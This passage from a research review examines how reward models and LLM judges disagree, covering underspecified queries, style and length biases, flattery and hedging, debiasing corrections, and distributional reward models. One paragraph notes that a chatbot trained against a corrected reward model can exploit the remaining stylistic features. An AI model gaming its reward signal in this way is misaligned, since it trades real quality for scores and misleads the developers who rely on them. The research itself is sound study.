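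Malaviya and colleagues come closest to measuring agreement between models. They took 1,881 underspecified queries and added invented exchanges with the user. A user who asks "Is coffee good for you?", for example, might confirm that they have hypertension. The chatbots answered the queries without this context. Five LLM judges then compared two chatbots' answers with and without seeing the context, and three people did the same for 100 queries per pair of chatbots. The table gives the average share of votes that matched the most common verdict.

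| Chatbots compared | Judges, no context | Judges, context | People, no context | People, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68% | 78% | 71% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64% | 75% | 66% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73% | 81% | 71% | 74% |

The gains are statistically significant for the judges but not for the people. Five judges who chose between two answers by coin toss would score 69% on this measure, so the judges agreed little initially. Some of the rise may simply reflect fewer ties, which judges could also declare but nearly stopped declaring once they had the context. The context also works as a checklist, so judges may agree more because they have an easy criterion, whether or not they had read the requests differently before. A control with an arbitrary criterion would help to separate these explanations.

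The context also changed which chatbot the judges preferred in all three comparisons, although the answers were the same. Gemini beat GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without context and lost by 46% to 54% with it. This suggests that many judges had shared an assumption about the user. If they had only been guessing different readings, the context should mostly have made their votes less scattered. People's overall preferences did not flip in any comparison.

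This experiment doesn't isolate ambiguity, because the added exchanges could also settle disagreements about style and values. They averaged nine questions and could cover preferred length, format, tone and even political views. Judges who had the context cited style less often when explaining their choices. A cleaner test would add one sentence about the task and leave out the user's tastes and opinions.

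More recent work mostly measures accuracy, and the gains depend on what researchers add:

- In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of search in the Yuanbao chatbot, a list of criteria for each query raised a reward model's agreement with people from 68.7% to 79.3% on 2,000 pairs of result sets. Pairs with unclear intent made up 4% of the total, or about a fifth of the remaining disagreements.
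- *C2* (2026) finds that criteria from a larger model help a reward model, but criteria that the reward model writes for itself make it less accurate.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that user profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject for reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.
- In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators preferred responses written with a user profile 50.2% of the time at the start of a conversation, but only 39.6% after four or more earlier turns. The conversation had probably supplied much of the same information by then.

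All four support the idea that missing information matters, but none reports how often two reward models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders before and after someone supplies that information.

### Several right answers to one question

A request with only one reading can also have several equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 102 prompts called Ties. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and many wrong ones. A reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one. It earns more if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. If the right answers range from 4 to 5 and the best wrong answer scores 3.5, the model passes the first test but fails the second, because the right answers differ by 1 point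 while the lowest of them beats the wrong answer by only 0.5.

Scores on this set range from 67.2 to 90.6 among the leading reward models and LLM judges. The next table gives the best scores of reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves on preference data from the Tulu project, the Skywork data, or both.

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
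| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |

With both datasets, changing the base model moves the score by up to 27 points. Some of that is chance, since Ties was the least stable category across seeds in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The length of training also matters, as a second pass through the Tulu data raised the Qwen model's score from 47.5 to 62.4.

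The difference between two models' Ties scores doesn't measure how often they rank answers in opposite orders. Two models with perfect scores may still rank "red" and "green" differently, because their margins between right answers are so small that training noise can determine the order. This would do little harm. But two models with poor scores may never disagree about "red" because both strongly prefer it, and that shared preference would train a chatbot to give the same answer every time.

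The benchmark can't show how reward models treat a request that needs clarification. Malik and colleagues left underspecified queries out of its safety section because developers still disagree about how a chatbot should respond to them.

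## Length, format and other matters of style

Half or more of the causes of split votes that *Diverging Preferences* identified are matters of style, so style is an obvious place to look for reversals. But a stylistic preference that reward models share makes them agree. Apart from ordinary training noise, style causes reversals only if the models prefer different styles, or if one has a much stronger preference than another. Differences over style are easier to test than differences over values, because researchers can rewrite an answer in another style and try to keep its content the same.

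### The strongest disagreements

Luo and colleagues designed their Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition to find the answers on which reward models disagree most. It has five steps:

1. Collect prompts from six public test sets, rewrite them to be harder, and draw 1,000 at random. The sets cover exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), general instructions (AlpacaEval), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag).
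2. Have five language models, picked at random from a pool of 20, answer each prompt. Five answers make ten pairs per prompt, or 10,000 pairs in all.
3. Score every answer with ten reward models.
4. For each of the 45 combinations of two reward models, keep the ten pairs with the largest gap between the two normalised margins. This gives 450 pairs.
5. Ask a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which answer in each pair is better.

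Most of these pairs are probably reversals, though a large gap doesn't guarantee one. The ten models' rates of agreement with the judge range from 25% to 92% and average 50%, as they would if only one of the two models agreed with the judge on nearly every selected pair.

Luo and colleagues published five of the pairs. In the table, a positive margin favours the answer the judge chose. The paper's labels contradict its scores in two cases, and the table uses the scores.

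| Request | Model that matched the judge | Margin | Model that did not | Margin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff | ArmoRM | 0.15 | Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | −0.59 | 0.74 |
| A funny, inspiring poem for Women's Day | Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.19 | Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | −0.43 | 0.62 |
| The best ending to advice about an aggressive cat | QRM | 0.07 | Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | −0.53 | 0.60 |
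| A way to use AI in healthcare | Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 0.29 | Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Wavelengths of light from hot metal | ArmoRM | 0.67 | Skywork-V2, Llama 3B | −0.10 | 0.77 |

In the lemming case, the Skywork-V2 model scored the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, while ArmoRM scored the shorter one 0.596 and the longer one 0.745. Both answers explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide, that the others wouldn't follow, and that a 1958 Disney film staged the famous scene. The longer answer adds that the film-makers used a turntable to force the animals over the edge, and that lemming populations grow sharply every three or four years.

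Luo and colleagues attribute the Skywork-V2 model's choice to a bias towards brevity. But the answers as printed are fairly close in length, at roughly 200 and 250 words, and they also differ in tone. The longer one opens by calling the question "fantastic". In the hot-metal case, the answer that the Skywork-V2 model scored lower also begins by praising the question, so a penalty for flattery could explain both choices.

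The paper sorts the cases under three failings: a preference for short answers, insensitivity to quality, and use of the same standard for every kind of task. The lemming case appears under all three, so the examples can't show how much each failing contributes. The examples are also hand-picked, and a Skywork-V2 model does worse in each one.

### Model error or divided taste

If people were evenly divided over these pairs, neither reward model would be wrong. To check the judge, Luo and colleagues had three natural language processing researchers vote on 200 of the disputed pairs. Three LLM judges matched the majority vote 92.5% to 94.5% of the time. When a pair divides people evenly, the majority of three voters is effectively random, and a judge would match it half the time. Evenly divided pairs can therefore make up no more than about 15% of the sample, which suggests that one of the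 two reward models usually made a mistake.

Milder disagreement is harder to rule out, because a majority vote hides it. Suppose that for every pair, 84% of people would choose the same answer, and the judge always chooses it. The judge would then match the majority of three voters 93% of the time, even though the voters would split on 40% of pairs. Three people from one research field may also have more similar tastes than three members of the public.

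Training results also give some evidence that the judge's verdicts track quality. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 disputed pairs labeled by the judge, its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, though its score for staying on topic fell by 5.4 points.

The competition provides very little evidence about values. Most of its prompts come from tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense, so it would have produced few moral or political reversals even if reward models differed sharply on such questions. The closest example to such a reversal is the poem for Women's Day, where the judge chose the more boldly feminist of two poems, but both celebrate women.

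Its ranking is also puzzling, because the Skywork-V2 model built on Llama 8B leads RewardBench 2 but matched the judge least often. Tests that control for style suggest a possible reason.

### Style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs good answers with bad ones for about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Except on the safety prompts, the bad answer usually contains a subtle error. GPT-4o produced each answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with headings, bold type and lists. Short answers to the general knowledge questions average 40 tokens, and the formatted ones average more than 420.

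For each prompt, the good and bad answers are each written in three styles, which makes nine comparisons. The good answer has the richer style (longer or more heavily formatted) in three of them, the bad answer does in another three, and the styles match in the rest. The model with the best overall score at the time, an older Skywork model built on Llama, was right 89.0% of the time when the good answer was richer, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the bad answer was richer. Of the 36 models with full results, 32 did better when the good answer was richer.

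This widely shared lean limits how often reward models reverse each other. FsfairX and InternLM2-7B come from different developers and different base models, yet on general questions where the bad answer was richer, they were right only 18.6% and 20.0% of the time. Because both usually preferred the bad answer, they can reverse each other on at most 39% of these pairs. Where the good answer was richer, the limit is 14%.

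The exceptions depend on the preference data. *RM-Bench* includes four 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu project, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different source. The table shows how often each was right.

| Preference data | General, bad answer richer | General, good answer richer | Maths, bad answer richer | Maths, good answer richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | 53% | 61% | 36% | 71% |
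| StackExchange | 20% | 89% | 16% | 86% |
| Nectar | 16% | 75% | 64% | 32% |
| Chatbot Arena | 13% | 88% | 14% | 88% |

On mathematics, the models trained on Nectar and Chatbot Arena could not tell right solutions from wrong ones when the styles matched, scoring 48% and 51%. When the styles differed, the Chatbot Arena model chose the richer solution in 86% to 88% of pairs, while the Nectar model chose the plainer one in 64% to 68%. The two models therefore disagreed on at least half of the pairs in which the wrong solution was richer, and on at least 56% of those in which the right one was. Models that can't recognise the better answer but disagree more than half the time clearly have opposite style preferences. On general questions, however, both models favoured the richer style.

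Large differences remain among newer models. Liu and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports accuracies between 54.8% and 93.5% for its own series when the worse answer has the richer style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 42.4% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma trained on an older Skywork dataset. This Gemma model and the best Skywork-V2 model must therefore rank at least 51% of such pairs in opposite order. They disagree because style affects them to different degrees, with the Gemma model following it and the Skywork model mostly ignoring it.

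This could also explain the competition's ranking, because a model that has learned to discount length and layout will lose whenever the judge gives credit for them.

The test has two weaknesses. The short answers are summaries, so a model that prefers the long version may be responding to detail that the summary left out. The formatted answers are GPT-4o's originals, while the other two styles are rewrites that may differ from the originals in unintended ways.

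### Rewriting an answer twice

*RATE* (2024) examines how to measure what reward models respond to. A language model asked to change one feature of a text tends to change others as well, for example by correcting typing errors. *RATE* therefore rewrites the answer, rewrites the result to restore the original feature, and compares the two rewrites. This cancels many of the unintended changes, because both texts have been through the same process. With this method, some of the apparent bias towards length turned out to be mainly an artefact of comparing originals with rewrites.

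Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 requests and had GPT-4o write one version of an answer with more of the feature and one with less. For a question about exercise, the version with jargon replaces healthy blood pressure with "hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the versions, and three people voted on each pair.

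On average, the reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, while the majority of people chose it only 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. For lists, the reward models chose the structured version about 90% of the time, about as often as people did.

These averages limit how often the reward models could have disagreed. If four models choose lists 90% of the time on average, two of them can differ on no more than about 21% of pairs on average. The same calculation for length gives 80%, a limit too high to rule out much. All four models also learned from the same Skywork preference data, so they were unlikely to have very different preferences.

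The paper reports an agreement rate for the votes on length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The rate is 71.9%, so only about 16% of the pairs had a unanimous vote, even after the researchers removed ties. For vagueness, the rate implies that 57% of the votes were unanimous, though the voters were three of the researchers. Length appears to divide people even when the rest of the answer stays much the same. The four models' scores on those pairs would show whether the models split too.

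Reward models and LLM judges seem to differ over flattery. The judges chose the more agreeable version 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often than people. The judges and reward models must therefore have disagreed on at least a quarter of those pairs on average. A developer who trains a chatbot with a reward model but evaluates it with an LLM judge would be using two different standards for tone.

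### Padding a correct answer

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models with more varied origins. Three are Skywork-V2 models, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small network. For each school mathematics problem, a Llama model wrote a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct solution. The padding raised the average length from 171 words to 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

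| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not recognise a correct solution of ordinary length, but it rewarded the padding. The four newer models penalised it. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers of these newer models overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since needless explanation makes a solution worse, but the penalty shouldn't make an incorrect solution score higher than a correct one.

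The newer models don't generally penalize length. Across RewardBench 2, all five models' scores rise with answer length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Part of this may reflect differences between prompts, which don't affect how a model ranks two answers to the same prompt. Among 64 answers to the same general request, the correlation is 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the Skywork models, and −0.06 for AllenAI's. In ordinary use, then, these models favor longer or shorter answers only weakly.

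### Sounding unsure

Tone gives the clearest example of a bias that reward models share on one kind of question but not on another. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of plain answers, and all five reward models penalised this. When only the correct answer included the phrase, accuracy fell by 9 to 31 points.

They also compared hedged and unhedged versions of the same wrong answer. A good reward model should favour the hedged version. The table shows how often each model did so on school mathematics, exam questions, and factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

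| Reward model | School maths | Exam questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27% | 38% | 31% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 3% | 6% | 24% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 6% | 28% | 63% |

The AllenAI model and the Skywork-V2 model of the same size both start from Llama. On mathematics, they prefer opposite versions in at most about 6% of pairs, because both nearly always favour the confident version. On factual questions, they do so in at least 54% of pairs, even though the added words are the same. Any estimate of how often tone causes such reversals therefore depends on the subject of the questions as well as on the models.

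Reward models also respond to how closely a text resembles the writing of a particular chatbot. Fein and colleagues measured how typical 4,800 answers were of each of ten language models. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text more typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.16 with DeBERTa's scores and −0.21 with those of the Llama-based Skywork model. These effects are modest and may reflect the quality of the writing as well as its style.

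### How corrections can push models apart

A small amount of training data can give a reward model a strong preference for a particular format. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added falsely labelled pairs to a training set. In 0.7% of the pairs, bold text was preferred to the same text without bold, and in 1.4% a list was preferred to the same text without a list. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on this mixture chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering out format-biased examples only partly reduced the preference, so the added pairs may not have been its only source. Even so, two developers whose datasets differ by a few per cent could end up with reward models that have very different preferences.

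Attempts to remove a bias can also reverse it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares several corrections that need no retraining. One estimates how a model's scores depend on length and subtracts that effect from the scores. The table shows how this changes the *RM-Bench* accuracy of FsfairX and of GRM, a reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

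| Reward model | Good answer richer | Bad answer richer |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88% | 50% |
| FsfairX, corrected for length | 60% | 80% |
| GRM | 87% | 46% |
| GRM, corrected for length | 70% | 67% |

The correction left GRM almost neutral but made FsfairX favour the plainer answer. The corrected FsfairX reverses the original's preference on at least 29% of the pairs that differ in style, although its training has not changed.

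Before correction, FsfairX and GRM seem equally biased on *RM-Bench*, but not on RewardBench, which doesn't control style. On RewardBench, FsfairX was right on 95% of pairs when the better answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter, while GRM was right on 90% and 89%. From RewardBench alone, GRM would appear to have no length bias.

Correcting for one feature may also strengthen others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several stylistic features that tend to occur together, so a chatbot trained against a corrected model can exploit the ones that remain. It cites an experiment in which two ways of reducing the influence of length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. If developers correct for different features, their reward models could become less alike even as each improves on its own benchmark.

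*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen the shorter, plainer answer. The models' agreement with people ranged from 20% for a Mistral-based model to 51% for InternLM2-7B, so these two must disagree on at least 30% of the pairs. These figures probably make all the models look more biased than they are, because selecting pairs in which the plainer answer won also selects votes that other people would have cast differently.

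The paper's correction, which adjusts the last layer of each reward model, raised agreement with people by 18 points on average, but by 36 points for the Mistral-based model and only 7 for a small GRM model. Afterwards, the five models' agreement still ranged from 40% to 70%, about as wide a spread as before. The lowest was now a small Skywork-V2 model. Before any correction, it had been the most accurate of the five on *RM-Bench* when the bad answer was richer.

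## Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

Most reward models give each answer a single score, and the gap between two answers' scores is a poor guide to whether people disagree about which is better. A distributional reward model instead predicts a spread of scores for each answer. If the prediction is good, a developer can use a wide spread to identify answers that people would judge very differently because of their values, their reading of the request or their taste in style. The quality of the prediction depends on the labels the model learns from and the shapes of distribution it can represent.

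### Mild majorities and intense minorities

The case for predicting a spread begins with what ordinary training does to divided votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input. It includes who the annotator was, which criterion they applied, and any passing mood or mistake. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on such labels ranks answers by a quantity named after an old voting rule, the Borda count:

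Borda(a) = average, over the other answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose answer A mentions the grant and answer B uses the space for something else. The values below are invented.

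| Students | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Average | | 5.2 | 4.4 |

A is worth more on average because a minority of students strongly prefer it, but the other 80% mildly prefer B and choose it. A choice doesn't record how strong the preference is, so the best-fitting margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of B.

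An answer's Borda count can also be written as its average percentile across people's rankings. A strong preference for one answer over another therefore carries extra weight only if the person ranks other answers between them. Suppose the developer adds four answers that mention the grant less clearly than A. Every student prefers A to these four, and low-income students still prefer all four to B. A now gets 20% of the votes against B and 100% against each of the others, an average of 84%. B gets 80% against each of the other five answers, so A has the higher Borda count, although no student has changed their mind.

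Two developers could survey the same students and still end up with reward models that rank A and B in opposite orders, because they compared different sets of answers. The effect is probably less clear-cut in practice, since a real reward model is trained on few comparisons per prompt and generalises between similar answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Ordinary training ranks answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every answer, but the Pell Grant example does not meet that condition. Average value is also not obviously the right target, because it can give a few people with extreme preferences a great deal of influence.

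### Adding a variance to each score

Their remedy is to predict how much hidden context matters for each answer. In the mean-and-variance version, the score of an answer follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance that a label prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version divides the range of scores into fixed levels and predicts a probability for each.

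They tested both models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The models' input did not include which criterion applied to each pair. When the mean-and-variance model was trained on the helpfulness half alone, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variance in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness half and only 53% for the two combined, so the model's scores did reveal that information was missing from its input.

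Predicting the spread of scores reduced harmful choices only when the spread was used to score answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The mean-and-variance model did so 31% of the time when the researchers used its average score, and 20% when they used the first percentile of its predicted distribution, which penalises answers with a wide spread. With fixed levels, the same change cut the rate from 32% to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 2 points below the ordinary model's. However, the disagreement in this experiment was between two sets of instructions, not between groups of people.

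*Diverging Preferences* adapts the mean-and-variance model to annotators who split. The original version ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike. The adapted version uses every label, and starts from the distribution of the difference between two scores:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ reflects that one person tends to judge two similar answers alike. The researchers set it in proportion to the share of annotators who declared a tie, and used it only in training. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same limits with negative signs apply to B. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators who give that label, and training brings the predicted shares closer to the actual ones.

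This lets the model distinguish a pair of answers that splits opinion evenly from a pair that everyone finds equal, which a single score can't do. The table shows the predicted labels for two answers with equal means and ρ = 0.

| σ of each answer | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | under 1% | 4% | 92% | 4% | under 1% |
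| 2 | 30% | 13% | 14% | 13% | 30% |

### How well the spread identifies split pairs

To rate how divisive a pair is, the researchers compare the gap between the means with the two predicted spreads:

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

A low value suggests a split. They tuned the weight λ on separate pairs. They also trained a five-class model on HelpSteer2 to predict the share of people who would give an answer each grade from 1 to 5. An answer counts as divisive if the model predicts both 1s and 5s. The next table shows how often each model favoured the answer that annotators chose, and its AUROC for finding pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

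| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-class | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Predicting a spread reduces accuracy little or not at all if the model learns from all the labels. But detection of sharply split pairs is weak. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are sharply split. If the detector's ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sharply split pairs and one for the rest, an AUROC of 0.615 means that flagging the 11% of pairs it rates most divisive would catch about 19% of the sharply split ones. Random flagging would catch 11%. Around four in five of the detector's flags would be false alarms.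 For the five-class model on HelpSteer2, where 15% of pairs are sharply split, flagging 15% would catch about 27% of the sharply split pairs.

Each AUROC varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the two mean-and-variance models are indistinguishable on HelpSteer2, and part of the five-class model's lead could be luck.

Research on other kinds of rating has found similar results. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports only a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance when models are given the item but no information about the annotators. Items with strongly opposed ratings were the hardest to predict, and the models often underestimated how opposed the ratings were. Such predictions would therefore be least accurate for developers who most want to identify deep divisions.

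### Why choices alone cannot fix the spread

If A's mean is 0.5 above B's and both answers have σ = 0.5, the formula gives a 76% chance that a label favors A. The chance is also 76% if the gap is 2 and both answers have σ = 2. Multiplying every mean and every σ by the same positive number never changes the predicted probabilities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices between answers therefore can't determine the scale of the spread, however many there are.

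The problem is worse when a model compares spreads across prompts. People nearly always choose between two answers to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ for every prompt and still fit every vote. A list of the most divisive prompts depends on these multipliers, so the votes alone can't determine it.

Estimating even the relative spreads of answers to one prompt takes many comparisons. Four answers have four means and four spreads, which leaves six unknowns once the offset and scale are fixed. The six possible pairs supply six probabilities. Most preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so a model can learn about spread only from patterns across prompts.

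Richer labels help distinguish the two cases above, because the cut-offs in *Diverging Preferences* give the scores a definite unit. With σ = 0.5 the model predicts ties 42% of the time, and with σ = 2 only 11%. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also argue that two-way choices are not enough when annotators differ in ways nobody recorded, and they make the case for three-way preferences.

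The anchor method adds a coarse quality label to each answer instead. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, divide answers into poor, middling and good. Let z₁ be the point on a standard normal curve that matches the share of people who put the answer above the lower threshold, and let z₂ be the same for the upper one. Then:

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Two shares are enough to determine μ and σ for each answer. With thresholds at −1 and 1, suppose 84% of people rate an answer above the lower threshold and 16% rate it above the upper one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1, which gives μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, μ is still 0 but σ is 2.

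Few datasets have quality labels, however, so in the experiments Fang and colleagues took them from a small Skywork-V2 reward model or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each answer has one label from one model, which contains no information about how many people would agree. Wherever the text makes that label easy to predict, this part of the training favours a small σ, even if people disagree strongly. The human votes still influence σ, since the quality labels have only a tenth of their weight, but σ no longer reflects human disagreement alone.

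The researchers also discarded every pair with an exactly even vote, and counted each tie vote as half a vote for each side. One of their four datasets, PersonalLLM, takes its votes from ten reward models instead of people, so a model trained on it learns to predict where reward models disagree.

Anchors often improved accuracy. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on MultiPref, RewardBench accuracy was 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model and 78.4% to 82.1% for the anchored versions. The gain nearly vanished with an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on HelpSteer2, where all the models scored between 85% and 89%. The Skywork model that supplied the quality labels scores 93.1%, so the gain may come from learning from a more accurate model. The comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same labels, which would test this. Fang and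 colleagues checked σ against known values only in a simulation, where the anchored model recovered it better than the mean-and-variance model.

### Allowing several peaks

A normal distribution has one peak. If half of all people would grade an answer 1 and the other half 5, the best-fitting normal curve is centred on 3, a grade that nobody gave. Fixed levels can represent both groups, but only to the precision of the levels. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, can predict a distribution without assuming a fixed shape for it.

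The method comes from image generators that turn random noise into a picture. The reward model FsfairX, with its scoring layer removed, converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small added network of about 12 million parameters learns to produce scores from that list. In training, the researchers add random noise to a known rating, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy rating and the text. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one possible score. Repeating this 32 times from different noise gives 32 scores, and their distribution can have any number of peaks.

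The main version learned from 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The researchers compared its predictions with repeated human ratings of HelpSteer2 answers. Their baseline predicts the overall distribution of grades for every answer. Lower figures in the table are better. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, in grade points, the predicted distribution would have to shift to match people's grades. The L1 distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of each grade, and runs from 0 to 2. Jensen–Shannon divergence also measures how much the predicted and actual shares differ.

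| Quality | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same for every answer | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same for every answer | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model beats the baseline on all three measures for helpfulness, but on only one for correctness. The distances look large partly because three to five people are too few to show the true distribution. If opinion were spread evenly over three grades, a perfect prediction would still have an average L1 distance of about 0.6 from the grades of four people.

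The predicted distributions also have several peaks more often when people disagree more. For helpfulness, the share with several peaks was 37.6% when people's grades differed by at most one point, 55.5% when they differed by two or more, and 63.2% when an answer received both low and high grades. However, 37.6% is a high rate of false alarms. About 43% of the answers have grades that differ by two or more, so nearly half of the predictions with several peaks are for answers on which people roughly agreed. Using several peaks as a yes-or-no test for differences of two or more gives an AUROC of about 0.59, no better than the detectors in *Diverging Preferences*, although the two tasks aren't identical.

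The peaks may also depend on how the researchers sample the scores. They chose the sampling settings that ranked answers best on RewardBench 2, not those that best matched human ratings. Raising the number of sampling steps from 10 to 100 cut the benchmark score from 65.6 to 49.4, even though more steps should normally bring the samples closer to what the network has learned. Counting the peaks under several settings would show how far they reflect the text rather than the settings.

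### What the models mark as divisive

*Diverging Preferences* applies its five-class model to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. The researchers used the model to score five leading chatbots' responses to each prompt. For each response, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, then averaged the five products. They read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of them (42%), the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and eight (16%) were underspecified. The researchers counted only these two kinds, so the other 42% could involve any other kind of disagreement, including style.

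One of the three prompts with the highest ratings asks for a description of a person in a linked photograph, and another asks for a "mature" fight scene between two video-game characters. The third asks for the solution to an integral in a linked image, which one chatbot said it couldn't view. The first two raise questions of privacy or decency, but the third is only about what a chatbot can do.

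One of the three prompts with the lowest ratings is about how governments could encourage walkable cities that put public transport ahead of cars. People disagree about this politically, sometimes fiercely. But the chatbots answered with similar lists of strategies, and few readers would give a competent list the lowest grade. The model rates responses, so a contested subject gets a low rating if every chatbot handles it in the same inoffensive way.

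The formula partly explains the emphasis on refusals. Someone who wanted the content may give a refusal 1, while someone who thinks the request is improper may give it 5. A reader who finds a good answer too long is more likely to take off a point or two. The table compares the formula with the ordinary variance for four patterns of grades.

| Grades | P(1) × P(5) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 5 | 0.25 | 4 |
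| Spread evenly from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 3, half 5 | 0 | 1 |

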